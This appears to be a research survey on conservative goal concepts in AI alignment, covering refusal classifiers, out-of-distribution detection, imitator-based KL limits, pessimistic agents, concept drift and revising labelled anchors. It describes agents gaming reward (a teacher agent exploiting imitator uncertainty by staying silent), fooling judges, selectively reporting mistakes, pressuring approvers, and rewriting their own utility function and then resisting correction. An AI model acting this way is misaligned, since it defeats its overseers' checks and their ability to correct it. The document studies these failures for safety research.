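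This result is impressive for ordinary classification, where no comparable guarantee existed even for intervals on a line, but it is less reassuring for an agent's goal. An agent that made 20,000 objects could make about 1,900 bad ones without exceeding the limit. If the objects were burritos, a single bad one could kill someone.

Refusal works well in the favorable case where the right concept is a single range of lengths. If the approved screwdrivers range from 150 to 250 mm, the classifier can accept every length in between. It refuses to classify shorter and longer tools until it reaches a length labeled "no". Without any short "no" examples, it refuses to classify the 2 mm copy. It makes no mistakes, but it may refuse to classify many good screwdrivers.

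All of this assumes that one of the allowed concepts is exactly right, and that what counts as right stays the same between training and testing. Goldwasser and colleagues relax the first assumption. If the best allowed concept is wrong on a share η of cases in both training and testing, the rates of errors and refusals can't in general fall below the order of √η. If η is 1%, that is roughly 10%, ignoring constant factors.

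They also describe a version that doesn't use the labels. It looks for any two concepts that agree on the training cases but disagree on many new ones, which can lead to unnecessary refusals. In a small experiment, they trained a classifier on lower-case handwritten letters and tested it on a mix of lower and upper case. The simplest form of this version was highly accurate on the letters it accepted, and most of the letters it refused were capitals. *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (2023) cites a follow-up by Kalai and Kanade on learning efficiently when new cases can come from any source.

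### Christiano and Yudkowsky on the most probable burrito

Christiano (2016), an AI alignment researcher, doubted that conservative concepts needed a special method. In a comment on the burrito problem, he proposed giving the system a probability distribution over what "burrito" might mean. The system would then make the thing most likely to be a burrito, which may differ from the most burrito-like thing.

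This gives sensible results in the number example. Suppose the system assigns a probability of 50% to all odd numbers, 25% to odd numbers from 3 to 19, 15% to the primes and 10% to the list. The approved numbers are certain to belong. Among the new ones, 7, 11 and 17 each have a 90% chance of belonging, 9 and 15 have 75%, and 21 has 50%. If the system has to produce something new, it picks one of the three primes, as it would if unanimity were required and the list were excluded. Including the list no longer stops the system from producing anything new, because a concept with low probability has little influence.

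Yudkowsky replied that the most probable case may still be extreme. He imagined a system that is trained on fresh burritos labelled positive and stale ones labelled negative, and then removes every trace of staleness. Suppose the fresh burritos are one to two hours old, the stale ones are at least a day old, and the system gives probability only to concepts of the form "less than t hours old". A burrito made one second ago fits every concept consistent with the examples, so the system gives it a 100% probability of counting. If the system also gives 5% probability to concepts that require a burrito to be at least an hour old, the one-second burrito drops to 95%, while burritos of the approved ages stay at 100%. So Christiano's method is conservative here only if the system gives some probability to concepts under which a burrito can be too fresh.

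Yudkowsky conceded that a system with enough imagination might think of such possibilities by itself, in which case Christiano's method could be conservative in practice. But he thought a direct approach might be easier to engineer for systems only somewhat beyond human ability. He also worried that the system might learn to model how people classify burritos, and then make a weird object whose appearance makes them feel certain it is a burrito.

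In a second comment, Christiano said he felt hopeless about relying on the system to extend "burrito" to new cases in the way the designers intended. But if the designers have a judge, meaning a process they can run to find out whether something is a burrito, he argued that the system only has to avoid mistakes about what the judge would say. If "definitely a burrito" is easy to learn, any system able to learn it could use it to earn a high reward, so the designers wouldn't need to add conservatism themselves.

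Yudkowsky thought this replaced the problem of extending the concept cautiously from samples with the much harder one of defining an ideal judge that would catch every poison. He also asked whether Christiano was assuming a machine that the system couldn't seize control of and whose builders knew about all the poisons.

Christiano answered that it depends on how powerful the judge has to be. If it must be extremely powerful, he agreed that building it looks hard. If it only has to be modestly more powerful than the system that makes the burritos, the designers could make it practical by checking a small fraction of them. If a judge uses 50 times the maker's resources per burrito but checks only 1% of burritos, it adds half of the maker's resource use on average. He thought it more likely that a modestly more powerful judge would be enough, though he wasn't certain.

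Random checks suit mistakes that a system can repeat without disaster. If the system starts making poisonous burritos and the judge checks 1% of them, the judge has a 63% chance of checking at least one of the first hundred, but only a 1% chance of checking the first. To avoid a mistake that must never happen, the system has to be cautious before it gets any feedback, which is why Yudkowsky wants the concept itself to be conservative.

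A reliable judge would still help with drift, because the designers could use it to label new anchors whenever they needed them. Christiano didn't think they could simply ask the judge whether something was a burrito and trust the answer. He expected some strategy would let the judge succeed, and called finding one the biggest open problem for his approach.

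## Conservative concepts under optimisation and under a changing world model

A conservative concept can make very few mistakes and still lead an agent to choose a bad case every time, because the planner picks the accepted case that scores best on something else, such as cost. If a wrongly accepted case scores best, the planner will choose it.

### Why a low error rate isn't enough

Suppose a planner can choose among a million screwdriver designs, of which 100,000 are good and 900,000 are bad. The goal concept filters the designs, accepting all the good ones and 0.1% of the bad ones. It accepts 100,900 designs, 900 of them bad. A design picked at random from these has about a 0.9% chance of being bad. But if the cheapest of them is bad, a planner that picks by cost will choose a bad design every time.

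This is more likely than it would be if cost had nothing to do with quality, because what makes a design bad, such as using too little steel, often makes it cheap too. Suppose 1% of the bad designs, or 9,000, are cheaper than every good one. If the filter accepts each of these with a probability of 0.1%, the chance that it rejects them all is about 0.01%. To have a 95% chance of rejecting them all, it would have to accept each with a probability of no more than about 1 in 175,000. If the planner searched ten times as many designs of the same kind, that probability would have to be ten times lower.

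The planner could also search less hard by picking at random from the cheapest tenth of the accepted designs, an approach called quantilisation. At most 900 of those 10,090 designs are bad, so the risk of picking a bad one is at most 8.9%. This protection weakens quickly as the fraction shrinks, and for the cheapest hundredth the limit is 89%.

A filter that made no mistakes would leave the planner nothing to exploit. Arbital leaves open whether conservatism is a simple enough idea to have no loopholes, or whether enough optimisation pressure would find a dangerous case even inside a narrow concept.

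### Detecting unfamiliar cases

Designers could add anomaly detection, also called out-of-distribution detection, to reject unfamiliar cases. An obvious method is to learn how probable each case is and reject the improbable ones. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, found that this could fail badly. They trained three kinds of model on photographs of common objects such as dogs, trucks and horses. The models then gave higher probabilities to photographs of house numbers than to photographs of those objects. One of the three kinds was the variational autoencoder, which Turner proposed using to measure a concept's volume.

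A very probable case can be unlike the usual ones, as a biased coin shows. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, 1,000 flips will give about 600 heads. But the most probable single sequence is 1,000 heads, which is about 10⁷⁰ times as probable as any particular sequence with 600 heads. A planner that looked for the most probable sequence would choose all heads, which practically never happens.

Many detectors newer than the 2018 models do reasonably well on standard benchmarks, but there are limits to what any detector can learn from familiar cases alone. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) proved several impossibility theorems and identified conditions under which detection is possible. Their extended version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), shows that detection can be impossible when familiar and unfamiliar cases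 overlap. Even without overlap, detectors based on fully connected neural networks can learn the task only if the number of possible inputs is finite. They conclude that we shouldn't expect one detector to work everywhere.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, found that detection becomes possible if a gap of known size τ separates familiar from unfamiliar cases. Their procedure considers every pair of sources that could have produced the examples, and accepts a case only if none of those pairs would make it unfamiliar. With a gap of τ, the procedure accepts any case within τ of an approved example. If approved screwdrivers are 150 to 250 mm long and τ is 10 mm, the detector never accepts the 2 mm copy.

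If the gap exists, this procedure would withstand any amount of search, because it never accepts an unfamiliar case. The gap may not exist for burritos, since a lethal dose of botulinum toxin is a tiny fraction of a burrito's weight. Garov and Chaudhuri prove that without a minimum gap, detection can be impossible even if the two kinds of case never overlap. This can happen even in a class with a VC dimension of 1. A low VC dimension was enough for Rejectron, but Rejectron can examine the new cases first.

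Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may succeed because the benchmarks have convenient properties, and perhaps because the test cases are average ones, unlike those a planner would search for.

### Staying close to an imitator

Designers can also apply conservatism to behaviour by training an agent to earn reward while staying close to what a trusted person would do. Since they can't write down what the person would do in every situation, they use an imitator, a model trained to predict the person's actions. Developers often do something similar when they fine-tune a language model with rewards, by penalising it for behaving too differently from the original model.

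The usual measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a single choice, it is

KL(π‖β) = Σ π(a) log₂(π(a)/β(a)),

where π(a) is the probability that the agent takes action a and β(a) is the imitator's probability for the same action. If the imitator gives an action a 1% chance and the agent always takes it, the divergence is log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits. If the imitator gives it no chance, the divergence is infinite.

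Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that this measure protects people much less when the imitator is uncertain. Suppose a trusted cook would never add a certain poison, but the imitator gives it a 1% chance because the kitchen is unfamiliar. An agent that adds the poison 1% of the time matches the imitator exactly. The cook's divergence from the imitator is also small, about 0.01 bits, but the agent's divergence from the cook is infinite.

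Their main theorem concerns an ideal imitator, ξ, which considers every computable explanation of the person's behaviour and gives more weight to shorter programs. Suppose something happens for the first time, an event E. For any value v below the best the agent could achieve, there is a way of behaving, π, that achieves more than v and satisfies

KL(π‖ξ) < d + K(U) + K(E) + K(v × ξ(h)),

measured in bits. K is the length of the shortest program that computes something, U is the agent's reward function, ξ(h) is the probability that the imitator gave to the history so far, and d is a small constant. The divergence here covers the agent's whole future, not one action.

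The proof resembles the number example, where a concept could match every label up to 1,000 and be wrong above that. For each program that predicts the person's behaviour, there is another that makes the same predictions until E happens and then predicts nearly optimal pursuit of reward. If this second program is 20 bits longer, it starts with about a millionth of the first one's weight. No observation before E can reduce that fraction, because the two programs make identical predictions until then. When E happens, the agent can switch to pursuing reward for a one-off penalty of about 20 bits, even if no person would ever act that way.

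More data helps very little because the limit depends on how complicated the simplest unprecedented event is. Cohen and colleagues prove that this complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. For example, they say that describing the simplest new event of last month takes only slightly longer than describing the simplest new event in your second month of life.

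No real system can run the ideal imitator, so they also tested an ordinary language model, Mixtral-8x7B. An agent played a teacher and Mixtral played the student. After each student reply, the agent received a reward between 0 and 1 for how positive the reply sounded. Mixtral also served as the imitator, and the agent could diverge from it by a total of at most 10 or 20 nats per conversation (a nat is about 1.44 bits).

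With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and each empty reply earned a neutral score of 0.5. The agent used much of its budget at the start to establish this pattern, after which staying silent used very little more. It also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more replies. With 10 nats, the agent could stay silent only some of the time. GPT-3.5 compared transcripts and chose the original model's teaching over the 10-nat agent's in 84.7% of cases and over the 20-nat agent's in 88.7%.

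A 10-nat budget allows the agent to commit fully to a pattern that the imitator gives only a 1 in 22,000 chance. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even 1 in 22,000 real conversations would involve a teacher repeatedly answering a student with silence, so the agent probably exploited the imitator's uncertainty, as the theory predicts. But the experiment doesn't test every step of the theory. Silence is simple in itself, whereas the theorem relies on reward-seeking behaviour being simple because a short program can describe the search for it.

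Longer conversations with the same total budget didn't make silence rarer, and with 20 nats they made it more common. The average per word can therefore be small even when the agent's behaviour changes completely. Total variation distance would be a worse measure. An agent allowed a distance of 1% could move that much probability from ordinary actions to its highest-reward plan, even if the imitator was perfect and gave the plan zero probability.

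### Pessimistic agents

As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose an imitator that takes the lowest probability given by any of its plausible models. Suppose it has three equally likely models of the cook:

| Action | Model A | Model B | Model C | Average | Lowest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cook a burrito | 90% | 80% | 85% | 85% | 80% |
| Order a burrito | 10% | 15% | 14% | 13% | 10% |
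| Build nanomachines | 0% | 5% | 1% | 2% | 0% |

An ordinary imitator would use the average, so an agent that always built nanomachines would have a divergence of about 5.6 bits. If the imitator uses the lowest probabilities instead, the divergence is infinite and exceeds any budget. The lowest probabilities add up to only 90%, and the imitator asks for help the remaining 10% of the time.

If the correct model is one of the plausible ones, the lowest probability among them can't exceed the cook's own. Any agent that stays within its budget relative to this imitator therefore stays within the same budget relative to the cook. Nobody yet knows how to approximate this imitator well in practice. Cohen and colleagues think a group of separately trained models might be a step towards one, but they hesitate to rely on such a group where a catastrophe is possible.

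An earlier design is pessimistic about the world instead of the person. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an agent that considers many world models that also predict rewards. It selects models from the most probable down until their combined probability reaches a threshold β, such as 95%, and picks the plan with the best worst-case reward across them. If a human mentor seems likely to do sufficiently better, or if every plan has a worst-case reward of zero, the mentor chooses the action.

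For an event E that has never happened, the probability that the agent never causes it for the first time is at least

1 − (1 − β)/w(μ_E).

Here μ_E is a world model that matches the real world until E happens and then predicts zero reward forever, and w(μ_E) is the weight the agent initially gives it. Until E happens, no observation can favour the true model over μ_E. While μ_E is among the models the agent considers, any plan that immediately causes E has a worst-case reward of zero, so the agent picks another plan or defers to the mentor. The reward-seeking agent could exploit an untested hypothesis of this kind, but here the hypothesis keeps the agent cautious.

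The designers only need a limit on how much computation it takes to recognise E. They don't have to define E, so it could be any disaster they haven't thought of. But the required pessimism can be extreme. If μ_E starts with a weight of one in a million, a 99% guarantee requires a β of 99.999999%.

The guarantee also excludes events that have already happened and events that the mentor causes. It covers an action that triggers E immediately, but taking an action that will probably cause E later counts as a separate event, which may take more computation to recognise. The guarantee holds only if the true world is among the models the agent considers.

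In the long run, the agent does at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it asks for help falls to zero. It can also outperform the mentor. In one example, the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between heads, which earns 1, and tails, which earns ½. The agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time, however pessimistic it is.

### When the measure of closeness changes

A learning agent usually measures closeness using its current representation, so a conservative boundary can move when the representation changes. Suppose the agent accepts any tool within 0.6 of an approved example. One feature is the base-10 logarithm of length, the approved screwdrivers are 150 to 250 mm long, and a chisel differs from them by 1 in the shape of its tip. Further training then shrinks the length feature without dropping it. These are the distances to the nearest approved example:

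| Scale of the length feature | Chisel | 15 mm screwdriver | 2 mm screwdriver |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.88 |
| ½ | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.94 |
| ¼ | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.47 |

At first the agent rejects all three. At half scale it accepts the 15 mm screwdriver, and at quarter scale it accepts the 2 mm one too. The approved examples and the limit of 0.6 haven't changed.

Anchors can reveal this. A 2 mm anchor labelled "no" raises an alarm at quarter scale, and a 15 mm one raises it at half scale. The designers might respond to the 2 mm alarm by lowering the limit to 0.4. This would fix the label of that case, but it wouldn't restore the old measure of distance, so the agent would still accept the 15 mm screwdriver.

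The distances between anchors can't show drift in a feature that is the same in all of them. Suppose every anchor is steel, and a lead-coated screwdriver is initially at a distance of 2 from them on the material feature. If training shrinks that distance to 0.2, the agent will accept the lead-coated screwdriver, but the distances between anchors will not change.

The boundary can also become too narrow. If the world model learns to distinguish thousands of shades of paint, it may treat every new screwdriver as unusual. Held-out "yes" anchors would reveal this if their paint varies as much as the new tools' paint does.

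The designers could store the old representation and accept only cases that are close to the approved ones under both the old and new versions. This prevents a later version from loosening the boundary, but makes the agent reject more cases. If each version wrongly rejects 2% of good screwdrivers, and these errors are independent, requiring a screwdriver to pass all 20 versions would reject about 33% of the good ones.

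The ideal pessimistic agent avoids the problem because its set of world models is fixed and contains every model up to some limit on computation. That set also makes the agent impractical. A practical version would probably use learned models, and if none of them could represent E, none could predict that E would be a disaster.

### The cost in usefulness

A cautious system may end up doing nothing. In *Conservatism in neocortex-like AGIs*, Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, considers a system that builds each plan from many smaller ideas, each with its own predicted reward. The system could score a plan by the highest, average or lowest of these predictions. Using the lowest is the most conservative choice, because one low prediction is enough to rule out the plan, but it would make doing nothing the default.

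But false alarms become more likely as plans get longer. If each part of a good plan independently has a 5% chance of triggering a mistaken veto, a plan with 20 parts has a 36% chance of surviving, and one with 100 parts has a 0.6% chance. The designers would have to set the veto threshold high enough that the system can act, but low enough that it catches real dangers.

Byrnes expects that if a system never acts, its designers will keep lowering its caution until it does something useful. The remaining caution might not be enough to keep it safe. This seems a serious problem for every method in this section, because designers can easily see when a system is useless but may not find out that it is unsafe until something goes wrong.

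Pessimistic agents face the same trade-off. In a forum post (michaelcohen, 2020), Cohen says it isn't clear how useful the agent would be if designers made it pessimistic enough for them to be confident it was safe. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, comments on the post that such an agent might always defer to its mentor. The proof that requests for help become rare doesn't settle this, because it gives no limit on how long that takes.

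### Asking a person

Arbital suggests that the system flag unusual steps for a person to check. This depends on how the system judges what is unusual, so it can fail in the same way as the boundary. If the length feature has shrunk, the system won't flag a 2 mm screwdriver.

It also depends on the person's judgement. Suppose people check the 900 bad designs that got through the filter, and wrongly approve each with probability 0.1%. If their mistakes are independent, there is a 59% chance that at least one bad design survives. If the misleading appearance that got the designs through the filter also misleads the people, all 900 could survive.

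Arbital also suggests treating a case as exceptional if it is the only one within the conservative concept with a special property the planner was looking for. This rule directly targets the accepted design that is easiest to produce. But every planned event is special in at least one way, because the AI planned it, so the rule could flag everything.

Byrnes instead suggests monitoring the system for confusion and conflict. It is confused if two of its trusted models make contradictory predictions, and conflicted if a plan combines one idea with a very high predicted reward and another with a very low predicted reward. He thinks a program could detect both fairly easily, even if nobody understood what the confusion or conflict was about. The designers could then pause the system, suppress each side of a conflict in turn to see what it would think, and reinforce the side they prefer.

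To make that choice, they would need tools that show what the system is thinking. The method also works only if some part of the system still objects to the plan. If every part has come to accept 2 mm screwdrivers, there is no conflict to detect. Byrnes isn't sure what should happen next when the system is confused, but he suggests pausing it if the confusion involves something critical to safety, such as corrections from its supervisor.

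The system could instead learn the goal of asking about doubtful cases. It might then become better at recognising and explaining them, but "a case where I should ask" would be another learned concept that could drift.

The kind of question the system asks also matters. Cohen and Hutter point out that a mentor who would never cause a disaster alone may still not recognise a sequence of actions that leads to one. Asking a person what they would do therefore requires less of them than asking them to approve a complicated plan. For example, a cook can make a safe burrito without being able to spot a dangerous nanomachine in a blueprint. But whenever the system has to ask, it can do no better than the cook.

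## When a labelled case should itself be revised

People sometimes mislabel anchors, so designers who reject every update that fails an anchor can reject the better of two concepts. Suppose 10 of 1,000 anchors have the wrong label. A concept that matched the designers' intention perfectly would fail those ten and be rejected, while a concept that had learned the ten mistakes would pass all 1,000.

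### Three reasons an anchor can fail

When a concept conflicts with a label, the concept may have drifted. For example, if the world model stops representing length, the concept may accept a 2 mm screwdriver labelled "no". When the designers look at the screwdriver again, they still say "no", so they should keep the label and repair the concept.

The label may also be wrong. Suppose only one of the five approved burritos contains a substance that nobody yet knows is toxic, and it contains 4 units. A concept based on the range of approved amounts then allows up to 4 units. Later the system learns that the substance is toxic and rejects that burrito. The designers check, agree and withdraw their approval. They still mean the same thing by "safe to eat", but the permitted amount falls to zero.

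Finally, the category behind the label may no longer fit what the agent knows. Suppose people touch two handles in a room and label the wooden one "warm" and the metal one "cold". The agent then learns that both are at 15 °C, and that the metal feels colder because it draws heat from the hand faster. Nobody mislabelled a handle, but "cold" turns out to cover two properties, temperature and how cold something feels. Both labels can stay if the designers want handles that are pleasant to hold, but if they want to stop pipes from freezing, the handles should have the same label. Touching the metal again won't help them decide, because it will feel as cold as before.

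### Carrying a goal into a new world model

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (Peter de Blanc, 2011) studies what an agent should do when its new world model describes the things in its goal differently. For example, programmers might give an agent the goal of keeping a region at a certain temperature, and define temperature by the movement of atoms. If the agent then learns quantum physics, its new model may not contain atoms as clearly defined objects.

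De Blanc considers models with a limited number of hidden states. Each action moves the agent between states with certain probabilities, and each state produces certain observations. The old and new models have the same actions and observations but different states. Let m(t|s) be the probability that the new state s corresponds to the old state t. The old utilities then give the new ones:

U_new(s) = Σ m(t|s) × U_old(t), summed over the old states t.

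To find m, de Blanc also uses a second map, from old states to new ones. The agent can then predict an action's effect in the new model directly, or it can translate the current state into the old model, predict the effect there and translate the result back. Good maps make these two predictions agree, and do the same for predictions in the old model. They also preserve what the agent expects to observe. De Blanc measures each mismatch by KL divergence and searches for the maps with the lowest total.

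Unlike refitting a readout, this method requires only the two models and no labelled cases. It also doesn't use the utilities, so the agent can't choose a translation for its high utility.

In de Blanc's example, an agent thinks it is in a corridor of four cells and wants to stand at the right end. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns that there are five cells. The table gives the best match he found and the resulting utilities, with an added column for an agent that wanted to stand in the old cell 3:

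| New cell | Matching old cell | Utility if the goal was old cell 4 | Utility if the goal was old cell 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 (50.3%) or 3 (49.6%) | 0 | 0.496 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The agent that wanted the right end still goes there, as most people would expect. But the match for the new middle cell is arbitrary, because that cell is two steps from both ends, while the old cells 2 and 3 were each one step from one end and two from the other. Suppose the designers chose the old cell 3 because it had a fire alarm that needed watching, and the alarm is actually in the new middle cell. The agent would stand in cell 4, because neither model's structure includes the designers' reason for choosing the cell.

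The search also got stuck at several different solutions, and de Blanc reports the best of ten runs. An agent that settled on another solution might end up with a different goal. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models.

Matching by structure also can't distinguish states that behave alike. If the new model splits the old state "sandwich in the room" into a real sandwich and a virtual one that produces the same observations, both new states match the old one equally well, so both would get full utility.

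### Keeping several meanings

Stuart Armstrong, who proposed the radioactive burrito, calls it "model splintering" when the concepts behind a goal break down in a new model, and he calls the task of extending those concepts "concept extrapolation". In the AXRP podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, he says that some old concepts have one clear successor and others have several. The everyday idea of temperature has at least two successors, the physicist's quantity and the feeling of hot or cold.

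The successors may all classify every past case the same way. Armstrong's example is a system that learns from photographs of smiling people with "HAPPY" written across them and unsmiling people with "SAD". It could be learning to recognise expressions or to read text. When it is shown a smiling face marked "SAD", it should generate both concepts instead of silently picking one.

The system should also generate possible interpretations from the original labels rather than from its latest concept. If an earlier version could only read text, its concept would have seemed clear. A later version that started from that concept would detect no ambiguity, even though the photographs never showed which meaning people intended.

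The agent could then ask for a ruling or look for a compromise. Armstrong suggests, as a placeholder, adding the logarithms of the candidates' scores. Suppose an agent has ten units of effort to divide between making people happy and making videos of happy people, and each unit adds one point under the corresponding concept. The raw scores add up to ten however the agent divides its effort, so it might make only videos. The sum of the logarithms is highest when each gets five units, which wastes half the effort but doesn't abandon the real goal.

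No compromise works between a goal and its opposite. Daniel Filan, the interviewer, points out that a concept could in principle reverse whenever anything new happens, such as the Bitcoin blockchain growing longer than ever before. Someone who wanted a high bank balance might then want a low one. Armstrong replies that nothing in people's behaviour suggests such a reversal, and that people would reject it if asked. He would guard against such reversals by preferring simple extensions and by using people's views about how their values should change. This seems reasonable for the blockchain, but it helps less with the handles, where both extensions are simple and people want each for different purposes.

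### Tests of keeping the candidates

In *Diversify and Disambiguate*, Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) trained a network with two outputs, each of which had to fit the labelled examples. Training also penalised any statistical relationship between the two outputs' predictions on unlabelled examples. Rewarding disagreement alone wouldn't have been enough, since a concept and its exact opposite always disagree but use the same feature. The researchers then obtained labels for a few examples on which the outputs differed most, and kept the more accurate output.

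In one test, every labelled photograph showed either a waterbird against water or a landbird against land. The unlabelled photographs included other combinations. The method's accuracy was 82.4% on the combination of bird and background it found hardest. A pair of separately trained networks scored 34.8%, and using extra labels to choose between them raised this only to 36.0%. Both networks had probably learned to classify by background, so neither was a good choice.

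*Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation/avoiding goal misgeneralization* describes a public test that Aligned AI, Armstrong's company, made from the smiling-face example. An algorithm has to produce both the expression classifier and the text classifier. The company reports a score of 0.925 when the face and the word conflicted in only 10% of the unlabelled pictures. Mostly random behaviour can score 0.75.

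*CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) tested the idea on an agent that plays a simple platform game. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same rewards. The researchers then put the coin in random places and gave the agent no further rewards. Their algorithm explored 50 of the new levels and produced both goals as candidates. A person could choose between them by comparing two pictures.

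| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
| --- | --- |
| Always moves right | 55.50% |
| Ordinary trained agent | 59.13% |
| Pursues the average of both goals | 65.42% |
| Pursues the goal a person chose | 71.70% |

A single answer made a clear difference, but the last agent still missed the coin in 28% of levels. Unlike the ordinary agent, it had also trained on the new levels, using its own estimate of the reward. The company was testing its own proprietary algorithm, so this is weaker evidence than an independent result.

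These methods depend heavily on which unlabelled cases are available. In *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) found that accuracy could fall by up to 30 percentage points when the mix of unlabelled cases moved away from what a method handled best. Having more than two candidates didn't help meaningfully. They also note that choosing among the candidates later can't help if the right concept isn't one of them, which Armstrong considers one of the bigger challenges. For example, a concept that uses length can't be a candidate if the world model has dropped length.

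### Should any anchor be permanent?

A few permanent anchors would stop small revisions from adding up to a large change. Suppose each revision accepts screwdrivers 5% shorter than the shortest one already approved, starting at 200 mm. Each step is small, but 90 of them bring the limit below 2 mm. Permanently labelling a 2 mm example "no" would block only the last step, while doing the same at 15 mm would stop the process after 50 steps. Fixed labels can be useful even when some are wrong, as with the mathematics model that stopped collapsing once it trained on stored answers.

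The number of permanent anchors should be small because each one might be a mistake. If each anchor is a very clear case with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, the chance that all of them are right is 98% for 20 anchors and 37% for 1,000.

The argument for making every anchor revisable is that even clear cases can come to look wrong. Armstrong describes a fairly straight line from the claim that "all men are created equal" to votes for women, and considers this a successful extension of a moral concept. An agent with permanent anchors from 1776 might have had women voting labelled "no", and would then have treated the suffragettes' argument as drift. A permanent label can also lose its meaning, as in de Blanc's corridor, where "the third cell" no longer identifies one place.

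These arguments conflict less if the agent treats every anchor as fixed while people outside it remain free to revise any of them. This would have let people correct the voting labels without letting the agent approve its own 2 mm screwdrivers. The designers would still need a rule for deciding when the agent's objection to a label is valid.

### Rules for accepting a revision

One rule is to accept a revision only if the reason for it holds whatever the agent gains. The toxic burrito revision passes, since the substance harms people whether or not avoiding it makes the agent's task harder. But a bad argument for the 2 mm screwdriver also passes. The argument that length shouldn't matter because it doesn't help to predict anything holds or fails regardless of the agent's gain, and it would also admit a screwdriver 20 metres long. The agent loses nothing by admitting that one because it never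 has to make it. For the handles, there are good reasons for both meanings of "cold", so the agent can argue for whichever meaning makes its task easier.

The rule also lets an agent choose which mistakes to report. Suppose 25 anchors are wrongly labelled "no" and another 25 are wrongly labelled "yes". An agent that benefits from "yes" labels could investigate only the wrong "no" labels and correct all 25 with excellent evidence, leaving only the mistakes in its favour. The designers can reduce this problem by choosing at random which anchors to re-examine.

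Another rule is to require approval from someone outside the agent. This works well on all three examples if that person has the relevant facts. They can reject the tiny screwdriver, check the evidence about the toxin and explain what they meant by "cold". But without a scale, a scan of the 2 mm screwdriver looks just like a scan of the 200 mm one, so they may approve it by mistake. They may also approve each 5% reduction in length if they compare it only with the previous one. Better questions can help. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) found this for robots that direct people's attention to the doubtful features. But if the agent is wrong about which features are doubtful, it will ask about the wrong ones. The rule also allows any change that the agent can persuade or pressure the approver to accept.

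The designers could instead require several separately trained models to agree on a revision. If five models each had a 10% chance of wrongly accepting a revision, and their mistakes were independent, the chance of all five accepting it would be 1 in 100,000. If they all made the same mistakes, the chance would still be 10%.

Real models share many mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 language models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when different companies built them. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was 84.3% accurate,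 worse than the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

Agreement is weaker still when an agent is searching for something that every model will accept. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, trained language models to score well with groups of reward models, which predict how much people will like an answer. The language models exploited scoring errors less when a group was used, especially if its reward models had been pretrained separately, but they still exploited some errors that all the reward models shared.

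In the screwdriver example, models trained on the same ordinary tools might all ignore length and approve the 2 mm copy. Models with no information about the toxin would all keep the bad burrito's label. Disagreement is more useful, because if some models classify the metal handle as cold and others don't, the designers have good reason to ask whether "cold" now has two meanings.

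## How an agent could reclassify the anchors or act around them

Outside approval of a label change matters most when the agent stands to gain from the change. Whether an agent gains by loosening its goal concept depends on which concept it uses to judge its plans.

### Judging plans by the present or the future concept

Suppose an agent has enough steel for 100 ordinary screwdrivers. It can keep its concept of a screwdriver and make 100 of them, or it can loosen the concept so that length no longer matters and make 100 million copies that are 2 mm long.

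| Action | Successes under the present concept | Successes under the concept it will have later |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Keep the concept | 100 | 100 |
| Loosen the concept | 0 | 100 million |

The agent keeps its present concept if it judges both actions by that concept, because 100 is better than 0. If it instead judges each action by the concept it will have afterwards, it loosens the concept, because 100 million is better than 100. In both cases, it may know that people wouldn't call the tiny copies screwdrivers.

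A third kind of agent uses its current concept but doesn't foresee that changing the concept will change what it makes. It expects to make 100 ordinary screwdrivers either way, so it might loosen the concept by accident.

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, studied all three designs. They call an agent realistic if it judges by its present goal and foresees the effects of changing it, hedonistic if it judges by its future goals, and ignorant if it doesn't foresee the effects. Let u₁ be the agent's utility function now, u₂ the one it will have after its next action, and so on. Each function scores a history h from 0 to 1, and a discount factor γ, which is less than 1, gives later scores less weight. A realistic agent maximises the expected value of

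u₁(h₁) + γu₁(h₂) + γ²u₁(h₃) + …

and a hedonistic agent maximises the expected value of

u₂(h₁) + γu₃(h₂) + γ²u₄(h₃) + …

Neither sum can exceed 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 if γ is 0.9. A hedonistic agent can reach this maximum by adopting a utility function that always returns 1. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a chess-playing agent that finds a bug in its text interface and types a command that changes its utility function in this way. After that, it only has to keep anyone from changing the function back.

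They also proved that a realistic agent avoids this. If it starts with an optimal policy (a rule for choosing actions), every policy it later adopts will choose equally good actions by the original utility function. If a new policy would do worse in some situation that could arise, the agent would foresee this and score the switch lower than keeping its current policy. Hibbard had argued in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) that such an agent would not modify its utility function. But Everitt and colleagues point out that he showed only that some optimal policy makes no modifications, which is also true of ignorant agents.

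The theorem assumes that the agent can predict the effects of changing itself, and it covers only changes that the agent chooses. It therefore doesn't apply if the designers' training procedure drops length from the world model.

### When the agent protects a mistake

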